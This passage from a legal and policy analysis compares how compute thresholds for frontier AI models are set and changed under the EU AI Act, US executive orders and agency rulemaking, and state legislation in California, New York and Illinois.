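Older models do not become safe when better ones appear. If a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations could help someone attack a hospital's computers in 2025, it can still do so in 2027, when it may no longer be among the 20 most advanced. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would remove the presumption for that model and for any new model trained with the same amount of compute.

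Erben and colleagues reply that society adapts. Hospitals can fix the weaknesses that the older model could find, perhaps with the help of newer models, so a once-dangerous capability may become less dangerous. Erben and colleagues also point out that the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. Their first reply is more convincing for software than for biological weapons, where defences take much longer to build. The second depends on the Commission using a power it does not appear to have used so far.

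Much of this disagreement comes from uncertainty about the threshold's purpose, which Erben and colleagues raise themselves. The threshold should rise with the frontier if it is meant to give early warning of new capabilities, but fall as algorithms improve if it is meant to cover every model with a certain dangerous capability. The Act is closer to the first purpose because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. A model that only matches what the leading models could do three years ago would not meet that definition, even if it could do serious harm.

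The second objection to raising the threshold is that efficiency gains allow capable models to be trained with less compute. Even an unchanged threshold therefore gradually misses more of these models, and a higher one would miss them sooner. Erben and colleagues believe that training compute has grown faster than efficiency, though they admit that the measurements are very uncertain. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because a lower one would also cover many old models. Limiting it to models developed after a certain date would avoid this but complicate the rule.

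Erben and colleagues also consider what would happen if companies stopped training ever larger models and instead improved existing ones with methods that need little compute. Thresholds would then no longer work as an early warning. They saw no sign of this happening, but their expert group finished its work in June 2025, two months before the release of GPT-5. A careful Commission would confirm that growth in total compute has resumed before multiplying the threshold by ten.

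Carey objects on grounds of legal certainty. He argues that a threshold based on past models can only follow the technology, so companies know how the law may change but not what it will require. He expected the Commission to use its delegated power often, but so far it has never done so. Companies therefore have a stable threshold, but more and more people consider it outdated.

Erben and colleagues respond to Carey that the regulator could publish a likely range for future thresholds, so that companies could plan their next training runs, which usually take two to six months. The range would not be binding, and an unexpected breakthrough could still force a sudden change in the threshold.

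A higher threshold would leave some companies less certain of their position. If the Commission raised it to 10^26, the presumption would no longer cover a model at 5 × 10^25, but Article 51(1) would still place that model in the systemic-risk class if it had high-impact capabilities. A provider whose model matched the leaders on most benchmarks would have to decide for itself whether the stricter duties still applied, whereas under the current threshold they are presumed to apply. The Commission could reduce this problem by adding benchmarks at the same time, which may be the best argument for using both parts of its power together.

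### Forcing or fighting a change in court

The law firm Pinsent Masons describes updating the thresholds as a statutory duty, and the word "shall" in Article 51(3) supports this reading. Under Article 265 of the Treaty, a member state can sue the Commission for failing to take an action the law requires, but must first call on the Commission to act.

Sweden won a case against the Commission in 2015 over its failure to adopt delegated acts on time. A law on pesticides and disinfectants had required the Commission to adopt acts by December 2013 setting criteria for chemicals that disrupt hormones. The Commission missed the deadline and said that it first needed to assess the economic effects. In *Sweden v Commission* (T-521/14), the General Court held that this did not excuse the delay.

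France or Germany would find it harder to win a similar case about the AI threshold. The Act sets no deadline, and the Commission must act only "when necessary". The Commission could argue that 10^25 is still a reasonable sign of advanced capabilities, or that the evidence on efficiency supports the opposite conclusion. The court would probably defer to such a technical judgment.

Once the Commission has adopted a delegated act, member states, Parliament and the Council can all challenge it without proving a special interest. Companies have a narrower right under Article 263, which lets them challenge a general rule if it concerns them directly and needs no further measures to take effect. If the Commission lowered the threshold to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a provider with a model at 8 × 10^24 would have a good argument for standing, because the presumption would apply to its model automatically. A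 campaign group that opposed an increase to 10^26 would probably lack standing and would need a sympathetic government to bring the case.

### The wrong type of act

Two judgments on fees show why the Commission must be careful about which type of legal act it uses to set a method of calculation. The Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to pay for their own supervision. The fee depends partly on a platform's average number of monthly users in the EU, and a provider's total fee may not exceed 0.05 percent of its worldwide annual net income. For 2023, the Commission set each company's fee in an implementing decision, a measure that applies the law to a particular case. It calculated user numbers with a common method that it set out alongside those decisions.

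Meta and TikTok challenged the Commission's decisions setting their fees in *Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission* (T-55/24) and *TikTok Technology v Commission* (T-58/24). The General Court annulled the decisions on 10 September 2025. It held that the method of counting users was essential and indispensable to calculating the fee, and that the law required the Commission to set it out in a delegated act.

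The method was "essential" to calculating the fee, but it was not an essential element, in the Article 290 sense, of the law itself. If it had been, the Commission could not have adopted it by delegated act either. The choice of act matters in practice because Parliament and the Council can object to a delegated act but not to an implementing decision about one company's fee.

The companies' win was limited because the General Court annulled the decisions but kept their effects in place for up to 12 months after its judgments became final. This gave the Commission time to adopt the method properly and set the fees again. The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on the question by late 2026.

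The AI Act raises a similar problem because the Commission put its rules for counting compute in guidelines instead of a delegated act. Article 53(5) lets the Commission set measurement and calculation methods by delegated act, so that providers' technical documentation, which includes the compute used for training, is comparable and verifiable.

Suppose a model's training compute of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP includes 1 × 10^24 FLOP used to generate training text with an older model. Without that compute, the model would be below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. If the Commission fined the developer for failing to notify it, the developer could rely on the Meta and TikTok judgments to argue that a rule with such consequences belongs in a delegated act.

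The Commission would have two good replies. First, the Digital Services Act required it to set out the fee method in a delegated act, whereas Article 53(5) of the AI Act only permits such an act and concerns documentation, not the threshold in Article 51. Second, it could say that the guidelines only explain the words "cumulative amount of computation" and that its decision rests on the AI Act. It could also cite the Zalando case, which the General Court decided one week before the fee judgments. The court upheld Zalando's designation even though the Commission had not adopted a delegated act on how to count users for that purpose, which the law allowed but did not require.

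The Zalando case looks closer to the AI Act, so if the court agreed that the developer's text-generation compute was part of "cumulative" training compute, the developer would probably lose on this point. The Commission could still reduce the risk by moving its main counting rules into a delegated act. The rules would then bind companies, and Parliament and the Council could object to them. But the Commission would need several months to correct a rule whenever developers changed how they trained their models, and someone could still argue that Article 53(5) covers only what providers must document.

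## Agency rulemaking and executive orders in the United States

The European Commission can amend its threshold because Parliament and the Council gave it that power in the AI Act. Congress has passed no comparable law, so American presidents and agencies have looked for authority in older statutes on defense production and exports. President Biden introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations into federal policy in October 2023, and President Trump's administration had stopped applying it by May 2025, both without a vote in Congress.

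### Executive Order 14110 and the reporting proposal

An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. To impose duties on companies, the president also needs authority from the Constitution or a statute. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 for the reporting duties in Executive Order 14110. The Act is best known for letting the government require companies to fill its orders first. It also allows the president to demand reports from companies, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

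Section 4.2 of the order, published in the Federal Register (2023) on 1 November, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These are broad models that could seriously threaten security or public health. Companies had to describe their training plans, their protections against model theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to find dangerous abilities. Commerce was to define which models the duty covered and keep the definition up to date. Until Commerce defined them, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* calls this the first living example of a compute threshold.

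Section 4.2 gives no reason for either number. A president does not have to give a reason, because the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how federal agencies make rules, does not apply to the president.

The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed would take about 100,000 Nvidia chips of the type Meta used for Llama 3.1. Running at 40 percent of its maximum speed, such a cluster would take about a month to perform 10^26 operations.

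The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, 88 days after the order. It did not propose a permanent rule until 11 September, in the Federal Register (2024). Any company planning a training run above 10^26 operations in the next six months would have had to notify the Bureau each quarter and then answer its questions within 30 days. The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds, and that new respondents would together spend about 5,000 hours a year on the reports.

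The Bureau invited comments on the thresholds, so a company could have argued for 10^27 operations instead of 10^26. The proposal also needed to clarify whether separate stages of training counted as one run. It covered "any AI model training run" above 10^26 and defined a run as any process by which a model learns from data. A developer that used 6 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and the same number for reinforcement learning would have used 1.2 × 10^26 in total, but neither stage would have crossed the threshold if each was a separate run.

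The Bureau of Industry and Security never resolved the dispute over its proposed reporting rule. Comments closed on 11 October 2024, and Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could direct Commerce to propose a new rule under it.

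### How notice and comment works

Commerce was using notice and comment, the standard American procedure for turning a general statute into detailed rules. It has five main steps:

1. The agency finds a statute that allows the rule and writes a draft. If the rule is significant, a White House office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, reviews the draft.
2. The agency publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and states its legal basis.
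3. Anyone may send comments, usually for 30 to 60 days.
4. The agency considers the comments, revises the draft and explains its choices, including its answers to the significant objections. The White House office reviews a significant rule again.
5. The agency publishes the final rule, which normally takes effect at least 30 days later. Congress can disapprove it by simple majorities in both houses, but the president can veto the disapproval.

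The Defense Production Act has its own version of this procedure, with a minimum of 30 days for comments. Commerce allowed exactly that.

An agency may reject an argument that thousands of people support and accept one from a single engineer. A commenter can obtain a change in the text or a reasoned answer, and a good comment also builds a record for a later lawsuit. The developer with two runs of 6 × 10^25 operations could have asked in a comment whether it had to add them together. If Commerce had ignored the question, the developer could have used the omission to challenge the final rule in court.

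Courts limit how much an agency can change a rule at this stage. The final rule must be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, so that people have had a fair chance to comment on it. Commerce could probably have raised the threshold from 10^26 to, for example, 3 × 10^26, since it had invited comments on the figure. Replacing the compute threshold with one based on a company's research spending would almost certainly have required a new proposal.

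### The AI Diffusion Rule

Export controls follow a different procedure. On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned exports of advanced chips, but it also restricted exports of model weights (a model's parameters). The restriction on weights applied to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the Bureau considered training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance.

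An exporter of such weights needed a licence for every destination. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* explains that the Bureau would presume refusal for all but a short list of allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could use a licence exception for most exports, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes in *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. A developer that published its weights for anyone to download needed no licence.

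The Bureau issued this as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency collects comments. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allowed this by exempting export controls from the usual comment procedure. The Act also excludes ordinary court review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so an exporter would have had to bring a narrower claim, such as that the rule violated the Constitution. The Bureau did give companies until 15 May to comply, and it accepted comments until the same date.

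The rule had received 67 comments by mid-May, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025). Nvidia said it would damage American innovation and competitiveness, and Microsoft objected that the rule's limits on chips put many friendly countries in a second tier. Anthropic wanted the government to keep the rule and tighten parts of it. The loudest objections were about chips and had little to do with the 10^26 threshold for model weights.

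On 13 May the Bureau announced that Commerce had "initiated a rescission", as Akin (2025) reported. It told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The companies that opposed the rule got what they wanted, but the comments are poor evidence of why, because the announcement came two days before the comment period closed and a new administration had taken office after the rule was issued.

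It is also unclear whether the Bureau ever published the formal notice. If it did not, the control on model weights is still in the regulations, and a later administration could start enforcing it without writing a new rule.

### How courts review a rule

A company harmed by a final rule can usually ask a federal court to set the rule aside. The court first asks whether the agency's action was "arbitrary and capricious". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court overturned the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule on automatic seat belts and airbags. The agency had concluded that automatic belts would do little good but had never considered requiring airbags alone. A court will strike down a rule, or the repeal of one, if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts its evidence, but not because the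 judges would have set a different threshold.

Under the *Chevron* decision of 1984, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still find the agency's reasoning persuasive, and if Congress clearly left a choice to the agency, they check only that it stayed within the limits of that choice.

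The major questions doctrine makes some agency readings of statutes even harder to defend. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that an agency claiming a power of vast economic and political significance needs clear authorization from Congress. The Court found no such authorization in the seldom-used part of the Clean Air Act that the Environmental Protection Agency had relied on to move electricity generation away from coal nationwide.

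### A compute rule under a 1950 statute

Suppose that in 2029 Commerce revives its reporting proposal, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations and the same reliance on the Defense Production Act. A developer comments that a compute threshold would miss efficient models that can match larger ones. Commerce could answer that it wants a simple first filter and can ask about smaller models separately. A court would probably accept this answer. If Commerce ignored the objection, a court could strike down the rule as arbitrary even though the threshold was defensible.

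The harder issue is what the Act allows. It authorizes reports that are "necessary or appropriate", in the president's discretion, to administer the Act. The developer could argue that this covers factory capacity and supplies but not tests of whether a chatbot helps people make biological weapons. In 2024 the Bureau said that the armed forces and their suppliers need to know which models are reliable and how an enemy might misuse them. After *Loper Bright*, judges would not have to accept the Bureau's reading of the Act. But the president's discretion and the Act's express mention of studies of industry both support Commerce's position.

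The major questions doctrine would be a weak objection to this version. If 15 companies shared the Bureau's estimated 5,000 hours, each would spend about 330 hours a year. Even at $200 an hour, the total cost would be only $1 million a year. Opponents would have to argue that the importance of AI makes any rule about it a major question, which would greatly expand the doctrine.

If Commerce instead required its approval before anyone released a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold and the statute would be the same, but officials could block a product worth billions of dollars. A power to demand reports does not obviously include a power to forbid releases, and a court would very likely want Congress to grant the second power explicitly. An old statute can therefore support a compute threshold for reporting much more easily than one for licensing.

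### Who gets agencies to change their rules?

Anyone may comment on a proposed rule, but the people who do are not a cross-section of the public. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason and Susan Webb Yackee studied almost 1,700 comments on just over 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001. Businesses sent more than half of the comments. The Yackees compared whether each commenter wanted more or less regulation with how the rule changed between the proposal and the final version. Agencies tended to move in the direction businesses wanted, but not in the direction other groups wanted.

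Much of the influence on a rule may come before the agency proposes it. In *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), Wagner, Barnes and Peters examined 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic air pollution. Before publishing a proposal, the agency had on average about 170 times as many recorded informal contacts with industry as with public interest groups. Industry later sent about 81 percent of the comments, while public interest groups commented on only about half of the rules. The contacts do not prove influence, since the agency needed data about factories that only their owners had, but they meant that industry had helped supply the facts behind a proposal before outsiders could read it.

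Lobbyists can also approach the White House while it reviews a rule. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) covers more than 1,500 regulations reviewed this way. A rule was more likely to change when only business groups had lobbied, but there was no such pattern when only public interest groups had. *Inequality in Administrative Democracy* (Carpenter, Dagonel, Judge-Lord and colleagues, 2022) examines financial rules written after the 2008 crisis. Wealthier organizations were more likely to take part and more successful in changing the text.

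Other studies found less business influence. Marissa Martino Golden's *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998) examined the comments on 11 rules from three agencies. Businesses dominated the comments at two of the agencies, but she found no undue business influence on the results. The agencies listened more to supporters of their proposals than to opponents, and seldom changed much when commenters disagreed. William West's *Formal Procedures, Informal Processes* (2004) studied about forty rules and found that comments rarely led to important changes, partly because agencies had settled the main questions beforehand.

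These results conflict less than they appear to, because small changes can favour business even if large ones are rare, and a study that starts with the published proposal will miss any earlier influence. All the studies rely on correlations, so they cannot rule out that an agency accepted a company's comment because the comment was right.

A compute rule would favour companies for several reasons. Very few firms train models above 10^26 operations, they alone know their training methods, and the details interest hardly anyone else. The Diffusion Rule drew 67 comments, close to the average of about 55 in Yackee and Yackee's sample. But AI companies do not always want the same thing, as Nvidia and Anthropic showed. Based on Golden's findings, one would have expected modest changes to a rule that divided its commenters. None of these studies gave reason to expect the Diffusion Rule's collapse,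 and the change of president is the more likely explanation.

### Executive Order 14409 and the White House Accord

The Trump administration returned to frontier models in 2026 but dropped compute as the measure. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June and published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to develop a classified test of what AI models can do in cybersecurity. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using this section to create a licensing system.

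Under the order, a small but dangerous model can qualify, which addresses one of the main criticisms of compute thresholds. Because the threshold is secret, though, developers cannot check their models against it. They can ask the government whether a model qualifies, but the order gives them no right to challenge the answer. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI and Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) warns that developers may have little idea where the threshold lies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the arrangement could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part.

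Companies influenced this order without a formal comment process. An earlier outline gave the government 90 days with each model, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Industry representatives argued that this would slow releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Trump called off a signing ceremony in May, reportedly after technology executives objected, and SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) describes the June text as narrower than the one he had planned to sign.

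It is hard to tell how much the executives gained in those last weeks. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, notes that the signed text is nearly identical to a draft Politico published on 22 May. If the order had been a proposed rule, outsiders could have compared the drafts and read the companies' arguments in a public docket. Executive orders have no such docket, so outsiders have to rely on leaks.

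Ten days after signing the order, the administration went beyond voluntary measures and used an export control directive to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its latest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive stemmed from fears that users could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone on 12 June. The episode was shorter than the shortest normal comment period. Slaughter and May report that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, although some limits on Mythos remained for organizations outside the United States.

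The White House Accord of 29 September 2026, which Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, is less formal still. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The signatories may still find it awkward to break a public promise to a president who can affect their exports and government contracts, but that pressure depends on the president.

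### What a later president could undo

| Measure | What it settled | How a later president could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | An interim threshold of 10^26 for reports, and Commerce's role in updating it | By signing another order, as Trump did |
| Commerce's reporting proposal | Nothing binding | By abandoning it |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Licences for exporting closed model weights above 10^26 | By ending enforcement at once and repealing the rule later |
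| A final rule after notice and comment | A binding threshold, if the statute allows it | By proposing a repeal, taking comments and giving reasons that a court may review |
| Executive Order 14409 | A classified cyber test instead of compute, with voluntary access for the government | By signing another order |
| White House Accord | Public promises by six companies | By ignoring it; the companies could also leave |

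The main advantage of Executive Order 14110 was speed. Commerce was collecting information from companies within three months, when a new statute would probably still have been in committee. But the order lasted less than 15 months, which is too short for a developer to build much around it, and a company that disliked the threshold could wait for the election.

An order can still have lasting effects outside the federal government. The 10^26 threshold disappeared from federal practice, but California and New York later put the same number into their own statutes, which no president can revoke. Presidents can also use executive orders against such laws, as Trump did with Executive Order 14365 in December 2025.

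A final rule would have been harder to undo, because a new administration would have had to defend its repeal in court. But companies could still have sued over the rule itself, even years later. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the usual six-year limit for suing over a rule starts when the rule first harms the company suing. An AI company founded in 2032 could therefore challenge a compute rule from 2024.

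Election timing also affects whether a rule survives. Under the Congressional Review Act, a new Congress can disapprove rules that agencies finished in the last months of the previous one, and an agency may not then issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress passes a law allowing it. For the Congress that met in January 2025, this covered rules finished from about August 2024 onwards. Commerce would have had to finish its reporting rule within roughly nine months of Executive Order 14110 to avoid this review, but it did not publish the proposal until September 2024.

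## Legislatures: how thresholds and model rules are bargained over

A statute is much harder to undo than an executive order, but its sponsors need majorities in two chambers and usually a governor's signature, so they have to bargain. Between 2024 and 2026, legislators in California, New York and Illinois bargained over penalties, audits, the size of the companies covered and the power to block a release, but they hardly changed the threshold of 10^26 operations.

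### The triggers in SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety protocol before training and to be able to shut the model down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage.

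The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered a model only if the developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it and that computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model became responsible for the result as a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency would have set both compute figures by regulation, subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models. If the agency missed the deadline, the original figures would have stayed in force. The agency could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation.

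Because of the dollar condition, the agency could have raised the effective threshold freely but could hardly have lowered it. At the price Heim and Koessler used, about $7 million for 10^25 operations, $100 million buys 1.4 × 10^26 operations. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 would have cost $84 million, so the law would not have covered it. Lowering the compute figure to 5 × 10^25 would have added no models, because a run of that size would have cost only $35 million. Falling prices would also have raised the effective threshold automatically, to about 2.9 × 10^26 after 2.1 years.

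Heim and Koessler called their price optimistic, so real runs may cost more. At twice the price, 10^26 operations would cost $140 million, and the agency could have lowered the threshold to about 7 × 10^25 operations before the dollar condition became the stricter of the two.

### Amendments and lobbying

The first versions of the bill had no dollar condition. They also covered models that performed about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, even if the developer had used less compute. Startups and open-source developers objected that better methods would soon bring their models under the law. By June, Wiener had removed the performance clause and added the $100 million condition.

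In its analysis for a June hearing, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reassured critics that only the legislature could change the $100 million figure. It also proposed amendments to drop an exemption for developers who could show in advance that their model would be safe, require outside audits from 2028, and let a state Frontier Model Division update the compute figures.

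Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade associations TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed it. The campaign became national because the bill, according to *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024), would have set a de facto national standard. OpenAI opposed the bill, according to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024). *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (JURIST, 2024) reported that Elon Musk supported it and Congresswoman Nancy Pelosi criticised it.

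Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it, and in August he accepted many of its requests. He dropped the proposed division, narrowed the Attorney General's power to sue before any harm had occurred, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care". Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Most of the bill's other opponents in the industry remained opposed.

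The August text also added the $10 million condition for fine-tuning. A fine-tuned copy counted as a "derivative" model if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this definition excluded a copy fine-tuned for $1 million, perhaps to remove its safeguards. The June definition did not exclude such copies. The change was probably a drafting mistake, apparently made in haste, and a court might have interpreted the definition to include them.

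| Provision | SB 1047, committee version, June 2024 | SB 1047, as passed, August 2024 | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute | The same | 10^26 operations; revenue above $500 million for the fuller duties |
| Fine-tuning | New covered model at 3 × 10^25 operations | The same, if it also costs more than $10 million | Counts toward the model's total |
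| Who updates the compute figure | Frontier Model Division, from 2027 | Government Operations Agency, with the board's approval, from 2027 | Legislature, after yearly advice |
| Safety duty | Reasonable assurance against critical harm | Reasonable care | Publish a framework and follow it |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Ban on releasing a dangerous model | Yes | Yes | No |

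### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) argued that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove equally dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict rules to a large system's most basic functions, regardless of whether the system was used in a risky setting or with sensitive data.

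Answering these two objections would require different laws. A law that covered small dangerous models would regulate more companies, including the startups that had opposed the bill. The performance clause in the first drafts would have covered some of those models, and Wiener had removed it largely to reassure startups. A law based on where people use AI would place duties on hospitals, banks and employers, but would do little about a developer that lost control of a model during testing.

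Newsom accepted that the state should act. He rejected the view that California had no role in addressing national security risks, said it could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted". But he wanted those protocols to be based on evidence about where AI was heading.

To override the veto, the legislature needed two thirds of each chamber, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. The Senate had passed the final text by 30 to 9. For the Assembly vote, FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists 48 in favour, while JURIST gives 49 to 15. Supporters were therefore five or six votes short in the Assembly. The legislature had not overridden a governor since around 1980.

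### The experts' report

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom announced that leading researchers would help the state find another approach (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). The group's three leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court.

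The group published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 responses. Academics, industry and civil society each sent at least a quarter of them, a more even mix than the Yackees found in federal rulemaking. Some respondents thought compute thresholds were necessary and others wanted the group to reject them more firmly, but all of them admitted that thresholds had serious flaws. The group strengthened its criticism of thresholds in the final version.

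Bommasani and colleagues advised lawmakers not to use training compute alone and, if they used it, to treat it as an easy first filter. They largely agreed with the governor on this. But they also wrote that compute might still be the most attractive cost-based measure, and they found practical problems with the alternatives. Risk tests were not yet reliable enough, and developers of open models often could not know how many people used their models. The experts also warned against general measures of company size, because small firms can build influential models and a huge company may only be experimenting with AI.

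The group took no position on any particular bill, so Newsom could point to expert support for his doubts about compute thresholds, and Wiener could keep one in his next bill without defying the experts. Most of the group's specific advice was about transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection rather than compute thresholds, and Wiener built SB 53 around those topics.

### How SB 53 answered the veto

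Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, a measure he had criticised, and still did not cover small specialised models. Wiener instead addressed the objection about burdens. He dropped the requirement that developers be able to shut down their models, as well as the provisions that would have let officials or courts block the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

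The penalties also fell from SB 1047 to SB 53. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 allowed fines of up to 10 percent of a model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required outside audits, but Wiener removed that requirement shortly before the final votes. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while several trade associations still opposed it.

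The $500 million revenue threshold protects small companies, but it is the kind of general measure of company size that Bommasani and colleagues cautioned against. It at least meant that compute alone no longer triggered the fuller duties. The experts had more influence on the yearly review, where the criteria the Department of Technology must consider closely match those in their report.

### Why the second bill was weaker

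The political scientist Charles Cameron studied this kind of sequence in *Veto Bargaining* (2000). Legislators do not know exactly what an executive will accept. They learn from a veto and may respond with a bill closer to the executive's wishes. Executives know this, so they sometimes veto a bill they would otherwise accept, hoping for a better one.

Suppose laws are ranked on a scale where 0 means no law and 10 means the strictest law anyone has proposed. If the governor's preferred law is at 3, he will accept anything up to 6, because a law at 6 is as close to his preference as no law. If his preferred law is at 4, he will accept anything up to 8. The legislature doesn't know which he prefers and passes a bill at 7. A governor at 3 vetoes it. A governor at 4 would rather have the bill than no law, but he may also veto it if he expects the legislature to return next year with a bill at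 5.

Cameron tested the theory on vetoes by American presidents after the Second World War. Presidents vetoed few bills overall, but they vetoed a substantial share of the most important ones when the other party controlled Congress. Congress often made concessions when it passed a new version of a vetoed bill.

The theory fits California well in one respect, since the second bill was weaker and the governor signed it. But Cameron expected serious vetoes under divided government, and in California Democrats held the governorship and large majorities in both chambers. The disagreement was within one party, between legislators worried about catastrophic risk and a governor who also worried about companies leaving the state.

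The concessions also did not address the most prominent objection in Newsom's veto message, which was to the measure that decided which models the law covered. Wiener kept that measure and weakened the duties. SB 53 is clearly less strict, but describing it that way does not separate the dispute over the measure from the dispute over the duties. The veto message alone does not show whether Newsom cared more about the burden than about the measure, or was persuaded by the experts' cautious acceptance of compute.

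Besides the veto, the evidence of risk also grew between the two bills. By June 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all reported that their models were close to giving real help with dangerous biology or cyberattacks, or might already have reached that point. Bommasani and colleagues added this evidence to their final report. It strengthened the case for some kind of law, which would have made a signature more likely even without concessions.

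### New York and Illinois

In New York, the governor obtained similar concessions without a veto. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on compute for such models, and it barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

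New York governors often sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it in the next session. Governor Kathy Hochul did this with the RAISE Act in December 2025. The 2026 amendments made revenue above $500 million the test for which companies the law covers, removed the ban on risky releases, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The duties now resemble California's, but New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, which is shorter than California's 15 days. New York also gained an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

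The new company test exempts some well-funded startups. A company with $60 million in revenue that spent $120 million training a model with more than 10^26 operations would have been subject to the bill as passed, but is not subject to the amended law.

Cameron's theory explains why the power to veto can matter even when vetoes are rare, since legislators often give way before the executive uses it. The New York procedure makes this unusually easy to see, because the public can compare the bill the legislature chose with the one the governor would accept. But Hochul also had California's law as a model, and the sponsors knew that Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill and signed a lighter one, so it is hard to separate the effect of her bargaining power from the copying of California's law.

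Illinois went further than either state when it enacted SB 315 in July 2026. It kept the 10^26 threshold but added annual independent audits from 2028, the same start year the California committee had once wanted. Large developers already had to publish safety frameworks in California, so the Illinois law required outside checks on work they had to do anyway. This probably made the audits easier to accept than in 2024, when they would have come with the ban on dangerous releases and the shutdown requirement.

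### The European bargain of 2023

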